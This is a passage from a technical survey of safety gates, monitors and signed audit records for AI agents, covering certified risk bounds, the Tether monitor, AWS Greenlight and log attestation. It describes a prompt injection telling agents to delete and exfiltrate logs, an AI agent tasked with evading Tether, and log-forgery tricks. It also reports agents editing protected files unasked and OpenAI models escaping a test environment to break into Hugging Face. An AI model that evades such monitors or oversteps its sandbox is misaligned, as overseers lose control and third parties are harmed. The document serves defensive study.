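In practice the probabilities have to come from logs. How often a logged agent tries a call depends on how its earlier calls turned out, and ordinary error bounds don't allow for this. Baheri and Wei therefore decide, before they look at the logs, how many examples $n_0$ of each state and action they will use. They take exactly the first $n_0$ and discard the rest. The engineer also lists the $k$ states to which each action could lead. If $R$ pairs of state and action have more than one possible outcome, then with probability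 at least $1-\delta$ every true distribution lies within

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

of the observed one. The distance here is the sum of the differences between the probabilities. If a pair has fewer than $n_0$ examples, the method allows every distribution over the listed outcomes, including certain harm.

The method then assumes the worst model and the worst probabilities that the logs can't rule out. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the bound on the risk in state $s$ with $k$ steps left. It is always 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere it starts at $\bar V_0 = 0$, and

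$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ can be any action that the gate permits in $s$, and $q$ any distribution within $\beta$ of the observed one.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the state is "working", "harm" or "stopped", and the agent has two tools, "send" and "delete". The logs contain 7,000 uses of "send". After 6,300 of them the agent kept working, after 700 the task ended safely, and none did harm. Nobody has ever used "delete". Either tool might lead to any of the three states, so $k=3$ and $R=2$. For $\delta = 5\%$,

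$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{7000}\,\ln\frac{6 \times 2}{0.05}} \approx 0.04.$$

Moving 0.02 of probability from one outcome to another changes two numbers by 0.02 each, which uses up the whole distance. With one call left, the worst case is that this 0.02 goes to "harm", so

$$\bar V_1(\text{working}) = 0.02.$$

With two calls left, the worst distribution takes the 0.02 from "stopped", the outcome with the lowest risk. The agent then keeps working with probability 0.90, stops with 0.08 and does harm with 0.02:

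$$\bar V_2(\text{working}) = 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.08 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.038.$$

The bound is about 13% for ten calls. If the gate also permitted "delete", the bound would be 100% from the first call, because the logs are consistent with every deletion causing harm.

This method is cautious. By the $3/n$ rule, 7,000 harmless calls would support a limit of about 0.04% per call, and the 2% here is nearly 50 times as high. The margin also shrinks only with the square root of $n_0$, so cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many logs.

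To build the gate, a program starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes one action in one state at a time until $\bar V_T$ at the start state falls below a chosen risk budget. It favors removals that greatly reduce risk and barely hinder a competent agent. It always finds a gate that meets the budget, since a gate that permits only HALT has zero risk. The same logs can be used to choose the gate and to certify it, because the 95% confidence applies to all possible gates at once.

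### Results on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one without entering a block of nine harmful squares in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the program built a gate with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs; without a gate, it would almost always have entered. Baheri and Wei then repeated the procedure on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk was below both the certified risk and the budget every time.

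The certificate overstated the risk eightfold, which errs on the side of safety but makes the gate more restrictive. The gate forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used the examples it discarded. Increasing the data from 3,000 to 120,000 episodes lowered this gate's certified risk from 0.189 to 0.023.

The second test used the file-system sandbox described earlier. Baheri and Wei built five gates from the logs of a competent scripted agent. The agent did nothing harmful in 4,000 episodes, so the logs contained neither of the two harmful sequences.

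| How the gate treats the logs | Certified risk | Harm with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the estimates as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids whatever occurred fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The scripted agent completed 99% of its tasks behind every gate, so a firm that tested only with that agent would have seen no difference between the gates. The first gate treats an event as impossible if it never occurred in the logs. Baheri and Wei's gate treats an untried call as potentially harmful, but blocks it only if one of the call's listed outcomes could lead to harm.

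They then put six open language models behind the same gate without recalculating anything. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, in three sizes, each at two settings for randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. After a refusal the agent could try again, but a fourth refusal in a row ended the task. The table gives percentages without and with the gate, for the less random setting.

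| Controller | Episodes with harm | Tasks completed | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0 → 0 | 99.3 → 99.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7 → 0 | 3.3 → 38.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 → 0 | 55.3 → 55.3 | 6.5 |

None of the seven controllers did any harm in the 1,050 episodes. On their own, those episodes support an upper limit on the harm rate of 2% for each controller and 0.29% for the average across all seven, so most of the assurance comes from the calculation.

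For the largest model, the gate blocked only the 39 injected deletions, so the model's success rate didn't change. The 3B model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the gate blocked this, the model often got the confirmation and finished the task, so the gate made it more useful as well as safer. The smallest model began every task with the forbidden permission change and never completed a task, but it always stopped safely.

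### What the certificate assumes

The calculation is valid only if the state includes everything that affects the next step. The statistical test that detected the missing confirmation fact checks whether the next state still depends on the previous state, given the current state and the action. The test found such a dependence in none of the 15 pairs with enough data when the full list of facts was used, and in 4 of 7 when the confirmation fact was left out.

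The test can easily miss a gap. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, it flagged only 2 of the 7 pairs, because each group then contained less data. An engineer can instead declare a tolerance. If the probabilities vary by at most $\eta$ with the agent's history, the bound for a task of $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For a task of ten steps, a tolerance of 0.02 adds 10 percentage points. Without the confirmation fact, the largest difference they measured between previous states alone was 0.18, which would add about 90 points. When they also took the previous action into account, it was 0.63. The only practical remedy for differences this large is to restore the confirmation fact.

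The list of possible outcomes must also be complete, because a missing outcome invalidates the bound. If an engineer lists "paid" and "refused" as the outcomes of a transfer and forgets "paid twice", the certificate is based on the assumption that the transfer is never duplicated. Including an outcome that can't occur only loosens the bound.

Finally, the environment must not react to the agent's identity. A file system deletes a file in the same way whichever model gave the command, but people may treat models differently. Suppose the approver at the payments firm reads every request from the old model, but trusts its successor and signs without reading. Approvals then become more likely after the switch, so a certificate based on the old model's logs no longer applies, even though the gate and the tools are the same.

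### When the facts themselves are uncertain

The gate in the file system could check whether the agent had confirmation, but a gate that protects personal data often has only a classifier's estimate of how likely a file is to contain such data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* combines these estimates over a whole run without assuming that errors are independent. Errors are often correlated. For example, a redaction tool that misses a name on the first pass will probably miss it on the second.

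In one of the paper's examples, file A is sensitive with probability 90%. The agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with file B, which is sensitive with probability 20%, and proposes to send the merged file to an outside vendor. If all three facts are independent, the probability of a leak is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.272.$$

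In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and never when B is sensitive too, so the probability is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. A gate that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more stops the file only if it uses this worst-case figure.

To find the worst case exactly, a program has to consider all $2^n$ combinations of true and false for $n$ facts. The paper's method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which turns the task into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The simplified problem allows some sets of probabilities that no real distribution could produce, so its answer can be too high, but it is never too low if the inputs are right.

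The researchers tested the method on 197 recorded command-line tasks and 377 recorded agent runs, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. The gate blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98.3% of its blocks were correct. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky command-line tasks. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier program with the same kind of guarantee. It was slower than that program on a set of problems from cryptographic software.

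These figures measure the accuracy of the calculation, not how often agents leak data. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, added a final sending step to each command-line task, and left out runs too large for an exact answer.

Size matters because the worst-case risks of separate files add up, like those of separate transfers. The paper acknowledges that its bound can rise to 100% on long runs, and the gate would then block everything. The paper also assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often, which seems doubtful when an attacker writes the text that a classifier reads.

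### Following data through a command line

Both methods so far need to know in advance what each tool can do. But a coding agent may propose to run a Python script, and nobody can reliably tell from the command what the script will read or send. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system) and holds its network traffic at a proxy. From these records it infers a series of simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload". If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

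Each file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", that travels with its contents. If an agent uploads a public status report, copies a confidential inventory into it and uploads it again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical. It would still block the second upload if the inventory had passed through ten temporary files first. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, because system calls can't show whether it did.

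The policy is a set of 24 rules written in the proof assistant Lean. Sistla and colleagues had a language model look for proofs that these rules guarantee seven properties over runs of any length, and Lean checked the results. Two of the properties are that secret data never enters the agent's context and that it never leaves the local network.

The proofs start from the inferred actions, and nobody has proved that Tether infers the right ones. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent told to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third version, after they had fixed gaps such as a way of linking files that Tether had missed. But a second AI model discarded any attempt that used a channel Tether doesn't model, and real attackers could use such channels.

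The main test replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks to compare Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that asks a language model to judge each command.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
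| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether caught all 344 attacks. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change between tries. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether once it had the policy. In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which a firm might well want to know about. In another 17, the agent had read protected files, for example by running a search command that opened every file on the disk.

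Tether's false-alarm rate over both benchmarks was 4.7%, which is high if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack. The rate may be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks.

The table covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. Of the other replayable runs, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require someone to judge content, such as whether a change to a file the agent is allowed to edit is malicious. No formal monitor can catch these. In a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, the agent used databases or background processes. Tether can detect these actions and block them or ask the user, but it can't tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. An agent that works with a database all day would therefore need either repeated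 approval or an exemption. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but these percentages probably refer only to replayable runs outside the main test, not to all replayable runs.

### Amazon's Greenlight

In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, which checks an agent's tool calls against a company's rules. It denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A language model drafts further rules from the company's procedures and logs. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a rule, the company can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked.

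Greenlight can deploy the rules to Strands Box, a sandbox that keeps them out of the agent's reach. Strands Box uses the policy language Dogwood, whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Sistla and colleagues, whose own system competes with Dogwood, point out that it logs events but does not label files. By default, Dogwood's rules cover at most the previous 24 hours, and tracking a confidential file's contents through two temporary files requires a different rule from tracking them through one.

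AWS chief executive Matt Garman says in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that mathematical logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, is more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Greenlight searches the possible combinations of tool calls and displays any that break a rule. If it finds none, Bice calls this a proof, but only for the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled.

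Bice's version is the one to rely on. Suppose the payments firm wants to keep money from reaching unapproved accounts. Its rules require an approval before each transfer, but they also let the assistant edit a supplier's bank details. A search of this kind could find the sequence "approval, edit, transfer". If the firm's model leaves out the editing tool, the search can't find that sequence, and the proof succeeds even though the danger remains.

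A language model can also make errors when it translates a written policy into formal rules. AWS says a related service, AgentCore Policy, automatically checks for rules that refer to tools that don't exist, permit or deny everything, or contain impossible conditions. These checks are useful, but none of them would catch a cap mistakenly set at 1,000 euros instead of 100.

### The four systems compared

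| System | What is certified | For how long | Cost in blocked work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | An upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm, for any model behind the gate | One task of limited length, 10 calls or 16 moves in the tests | 4.2% of pairs of state and action in the file system, 50.5% on the grid | The state contains every relevant fact, the list of outcomes is complete, the environment ignores the agent's identity, and stopping is safe |
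| *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* | An upper bound on the probability that a proposed call breaks a rule | The run so far and the proposed call | Up to 1.7% of blocks were unnecessary in the agent tests | The error rates of the tools are right, attackers can't raise them, and the effect of each tool is known |
| Tether | Seven properties of the policy | Runs of any length | 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs, plus work with databases and background processes | Tether infers the right actions, the files start with the right labels, and the sandbox holds |
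| Greenlight | No modelled sequence of calls breaks the stated rules | Every sequence in the customer's model | No figures in the launch reports | The customer has modelled the right system and chosen the right rules |

The figures for how much the gates hinder agents are not comparable, because each group counted something different. A gate can forbid half of all state-action pairs without stopping any tasks, if the agent never needs those actions. For a firm, the most useful figure is probably the share of harmless runs that the gate interrupts, and only Tether's tests measured it on realistic work.

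The time limits differ because the claims are of different types. A yes/no rule that every permitted step preserves holds however many steps the agent takes, whereas a bound on a probability usually grows with each step. A firm can therefore use exact rules for everything it can state exactly, such as where files may go, and save its risk budget for facts that need a classifier. Sistla and colleagues suggest extending Tether in this way, with trusted classifiers supplying actions that it can't infer from system calls. Tether's guarantees would then depend on the classifiers being right.

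All four systems also need complete mediation, and none of the tests allowed an agent to try every way around the gate. The Qwen2.5 models could act only by naming one of six tools. The recorded runs came from agents that had no gate, and the agent that attacked Tether could use only channels included in Tether's model.

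## Signed records and what they prove

A firm that runs a gate will often have to show someone else, such as an insurer or a court, what its agent did. The usual evidence is a log with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. People may infer up to four claims from such a log, and each needs different support.

| Claim | What supports it | How it could be false for a 40-euro payment |
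|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the record | Signatures, hash chains and public logs | Someone changed the amount afterwards |
| The record came from this machine and this software | Hardware attestation | Another program wrote the entry |
| The event happened as described | Independent observation of the effect | The bank never made the transfer |
| The event was safe | A check against a rule, if the rule is right | The money went to a stranger |

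Each claim can be false even if all the claims above it are true. In the example with the forged bank details, the money would be gone even if the record were unaltered, came from the right software and matched the bank's statement. A draft on agent records at the IETF, which develops internet standards, therefore limits its evidence to a record's integrity, origin and place in time. It does not cover whether the action was correct or legal.

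*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence in one certificate. It uses signatures only to show who made a statement, and relies on authenticated observations of outside services for facts about those services.

### A hash chain with three entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short digest. In a *hash chain*, each log entry also stores the digest of the entry before it, so every digest depends on the whole history. Consider the day on which the payments assistant sent 40, 35 and 30 euros and exceeded its cap. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the digest be the last two digits of seven times the previous digest plus the amount:

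$$h_i = (7\,h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 100, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

| Entry | Original amount | Original digest | Forged amount | Recalculated digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Suppose someone changes the second amount to 25, which lowers the day's total from 105 to 95 euros and hides the violation. The second entry's digest is now 5, but the third entry still stores 15, so a checker finds the mismatch. The forger can replace the 15 with a 5, but this changes the last digest from 35 to 65. The forged chain is now consistent, and only someone who already knows that the last digest was 35 can detect the change.

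The last digest therefore has to be kept where the forger can't change it. If the gate signs it, an outsider without the key can't sign 65 instead. But the firm owns the gate and may be able to sign a new version. A public log protects an auditor against this if the firm has to submit each day's last digest and the log's operator only ever adds entries. Such logs usually arrange their digests in a tree, so about 20 digests are enough to prove that one entry is among a million.

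The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the forger could make the last digest 35 again by also changing the third amount to 0. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which there is no publicly known practical way to find such a match.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that requires a SHA-256 hash chain but makes signatures optional. Without a signature or an outside copy of the last digest, whoever keeps the log can alter entries and recalculate the entire chain.

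A chain cannot reveal an event that was never added to it, so an intact record can still be incomplete. Khare, who develops a recording tool for coding agents, points out that each recording method captures only part of a session. A proxy, for example, captures only the requests that pass through it.

### What the hardware vouches for

*Hardware attestation* supports the claim about a record's origin. Some processors can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The processor computes a digest, called a measurement, of the software it loads there and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who knows the digest of the approved software can check whether that software was loaded.

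*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses a signed document to stop developers from falsely advertising safety measures. The developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail in a protected environment. The document contains digests of the guardrail's code and the agent's response, so a user can check offline that the response came from a system with this guardrail. The user still has to judge whether the guardrail is any good.

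TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for records of this kind. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. Version 0.1 is still a draft. Its example record describes a payments agent.

| Part of the record | Example | What the hardware's signature leaves open |
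|---|---|---|
| Machine and software | An AMD processor and a measurement | Whether the measured software has bugs |
| Model | Name, version and a digest of its weights | Whether the digest is right, if the model runs on its vendor's servers |
| Policy | A digest, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | Whether the policy is adequate |
| Data | Class "confidential" | Whether someone chose the right class |
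| Tool calls | A digest of the transcript and a count of 3 | Whether the tools did what they reported |

The record also names a verifier that has assessed the evidence, and links to an entry in a public log. It contains a digest of the tool calls but not the calls themselves, so an auditor also needs the transcript and can use the digest to check whether it is the right one.

The hardware directly attests only to the loaded software. That software produces everything else in the record, which is only as reliable as the software and its inputs. A measurement taken at startup also can't rule out later interference with the program. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) therefore treats the platform, the software image and the behaviour of the running program as three separate layers of evidence.

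According to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026), the records don't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. The project's documentation adds that TRACE doesn't record the model's reasoning or protect against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a signing key this way could forge records. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, claims more than the documentation does, saying that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The records can prove what the attested software recorded, but this matches what the agents did only if the software captured everything and the outside services reported accurately.

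### Sent or confirmed

Even perfect attestation of the gate would not show that the bank made a transfer. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) makes this point about current attestation methods in general and proposes a separate receipt for the outcome of each action.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) builds the distinction into its record format. Each record, or capsule, covers one action and gives the status of its effect. SCITT is a set of standards for public logs of signed statements. Mih's text is an individual's proposal to the IETF, not an adopted standard.

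| Status | Payments example | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The assistant intends to send 40 euros | No digest of a request or a reply |
| Dispatched | The order has gone out, but nobody has seen a result | No digest of a reply |
| Confirmed | The bank has replied that it made the transfer | A digest of the actual reply |
| Failed | The bank has reported an error | A digest of the error message is optional |
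| Reverted | The bank has returned the money | A reference to the original transfer |

A checker must reject a record marked "confirmed" that has no digest of a reply. This matters in the earlier case where the software resent a transfer because the bank was slow. A "dispatched" record means the outcome is unknown, so the software should ask the bank before it tries again. When the reply arrives, it goes into a new capsule that refers to the old one, and the old one stays unchanged.

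The digest doesn't prove that the reply was genuine, because a dishonest producer could invent a reply and compute its digest. Each capsule therefore also records whether the gate observed the effect directly or the program that carried out the action merely reported that it was done. A separate field grades how much signed evidence from the other party the record contains. For a payment, the best evidence would be a confirmation signed by the bank.

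The format also requires a capsule for every refusal, error and timeout. A log of only successful transfers can look the same whether the gate works or allows everything. Records of refusals show that the gate blocked something on those occasions. They also give a firm the count of attempted violations it needs to estimate the gate's reliability.

### Two proposals for certifying actions

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine permission, effect and history in one certificate for a whole run. A contract states what the agent may do, and a recorder signs each event. A program issues the certificate only if the record is well formed and passes five checks:

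1. The run begins with a signed permission under a contract that is still valid.
2. Every action with an effect points to a gate decision that allowed it.
3. No effect follows from a refused action.
4. The hash chain and its signatures are intact.
5. The stored inputs match their digests, so that someone can replay the run.

If nobody has compromised the gate or the recorder, the probability that an attacker gets a certificate for a run that broke the guarantees is at most

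$$\text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}.$$

The negligible part covers forged signatures and digest collisions. The term $\epsilon_{\text{tc}}$ is the probability that an action went unrecorded, $\epsilon_{\text{dep}}$ is the probability that the run used an undeclared input, and $\epsilon_{\text{clock}}$ is the probability that the recorder's clock ran backwards. These three probabilities depend on how the firm runs its system, and cryptography can't reduce them.

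To keep $\epsilon_{\text{tc}}$ low, only one component holds the credentials for actions, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each action. If the component crashes after the entry is recorded but before it acts, the log contains an action that never happened. Under Mih's rule, such an entry could not count as confirmed.

In tests, a prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, an overhead of 66% for a run with a single action and 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel actions. It rejected every record in 10,000 trials with altered logs and 10,000 with actions that had skipped the gate, and it rejected no genuine records. Rhodes and Kang say these results confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, because the checks are designed to reject such records. The actions that skipped the gate were also in the log, and the prototype would not have detected an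 action that was never recorded.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) addresses companies whose agents run on several vendors' platforms. The same upload may be a typed command on one platform and a step in a hosted session on another. Wang proposes attaching a certificate to each important action and filling it in at five points: the decision whether to allow the action, the opening of the record, the agent's assumptions, any approval, and the outcome. The certificate records whether the action used a company or a personal account, and whether an approval could have stopped it, because some platforms report actions only after they happen.

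The evaluation ran 24 test cases on each of four types of platform, for 96 runs in all. The system made the expected decision every time, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. Without the facts about accounts and destinations, its accuracy fell to 87.5%. Removing the digests that protect the record did not change its decisions, but none of the records could then be verified against a stable digest.

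The perfect score is weak evidence, because the company keeps the cases and thresholds secret and the benchmark uses the same decision categories as the system. The receipt coverage is more informative. All the records counted as ready for replay, but they contained only 51.6% of the receipts expected from the platforms. A certificate can therefore be complete by its own standard while missing about half of those receipts.

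*Proof of Execution* seems better suited to the payments firm, which can put all its credentials behind one gate. A company that relies on other vendors' platforms may have to settle for *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, which at least records where its control was weak.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The data auditors need to check these records may be confidential. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The firm could prove that the transfers behind a published digest never exceeded 100 euros a day, without disclosing any payee. An IETF draft on inference chains (2026) describes proofs that would show, without revealing a network's weights, that the network used those weights to produce a particular output. Unlike attestation, such a proof doesn't depend on a hardware manufacturer.

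The main drawback is that proving a large network ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. A proof about a few daily totals would take much less. Rhodes and Kang leave to future work a zero-knowledge version of their certificate, which would hide the log but not make it more accurate.

### Certification while the system runs

Certifiers traditionally examine software and all its supporting evidence in final form, before anyone uses it. In *Runtime Certification?*, Rushby (2008) observes that developers often settle a system's configuration much later, sometimes while it is running. He proposes basing certification on an *assurance case*, an explicit argument that connects safety goals to evidence, and letting runtime monitors supply part of that evidence. A related paper, *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, calls this "just-in-time certification".

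The payments assistant should transfer at most 100 euros a day out of the account. The firm has a proof about the gate in advance. It can use attestation each morning to check that the gate running is the one the proof covers, and read the bank statement each evening to check that no transfer bypassed it. If the statement lists an unknown transfer, the argument no longer holds and the firm should suspend the assistant.

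*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *runtime assurance contract* that specifies how an agent's authority changes with the evidence. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every check passes. An approval lapses if the rule, the context or the proposed action changes. A missing record counts as a system failure rather than a gap to fill in later.

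Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding up weighted risk signals $m_i$ and allowing an action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau.$$

In one vendor's published example, a request for someone's password gets a risk of 0.85 and a weight of 0.45. The product is 0.38, well under the threshold of 0.6, so the request goes through. For yes/no signals that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that the weighted sum makes the same decisions as the mandatory checks exactly when the threshold $\tau$ is no larger than the smallest weight. Any single signal is then enough to block the action.

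In a test with 63 coding actions that should have been blocked, the sum with the vendor's settings allowed 56 and the mandatory checks allowed none. But Zabolotnii had written the cases and used them to improve the checks. Another company's model then wrote 79 harmful cases without seeing the checks, which allowed 35 of them. After Zabolotnii excluded test errors and cases outside the checks' scope, the checks had allowed 16 of the remaining 62 (26%). A well-tuned sum allowed the same cases, because changing how signals are combined cannot make up for a missing signal.

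### The logging duty in EU law

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system after release and during use. Systems for remote biometric identification must also record the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

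The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set these dates. High-risk systems probably include an assistant that screens job applicants but not one that only pays a firm's bills.

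Article 12 doesn't mention signatures or hash chains, so it requires a log but doesn't require protection against the log's owner altering it. Technical standards may add detail. According to VDE, a German technical association, ISO was about to publish a standard on AI system logging in 2026, and the draft European standard EN 18229-1 refers to it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs also miss failures in how people and AI systems share work. For example, a log may record an approval without showing whether the approver knew what to check.

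### Do signed logs deserve their authority?

Signed logs can make a system look safer than it is. A TRACE record can contain the word "affirming", which describes the result of checking the evidence but could easily be mistaken for a judgement of the agent's conduct. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract permits harmful actions, their system will certify a harmful run. A firm could also show an insurer a thousand valid signatures, but records of the past can't settle the insurer's question about next year.

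The main argument for signed records is that they let people determine who was at fault. In the forged bank details case, suppose the approver signed the amount together with the account number, and the bank signed its confirmation. If both records name the stranger's account, the approver was deceived, but if only the bank's does, something changed the account number after the approval. Signatures also help when a vendor signs "confirmed" for a transfer that the bank never made. The firm can then prove that the vendor made a false statement, which the vendor could otherwise deny making.

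A dispute in July 2026 shows both the need for such records and their limits. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces (Ticong, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, 2026). About a month later, OpenAI published a 38-page report that it had worked on with outside investigators (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

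If a public log had received digests of those traces as the agents ran, Hugging Face could have checked that any traces it later obtained were unaltered and that no logged traces were missing. The digests could not have forced OpenAI to release anything, or revealed actions that its software never recorded. To find those actions, Hugging Face would still have needed its own server logs.
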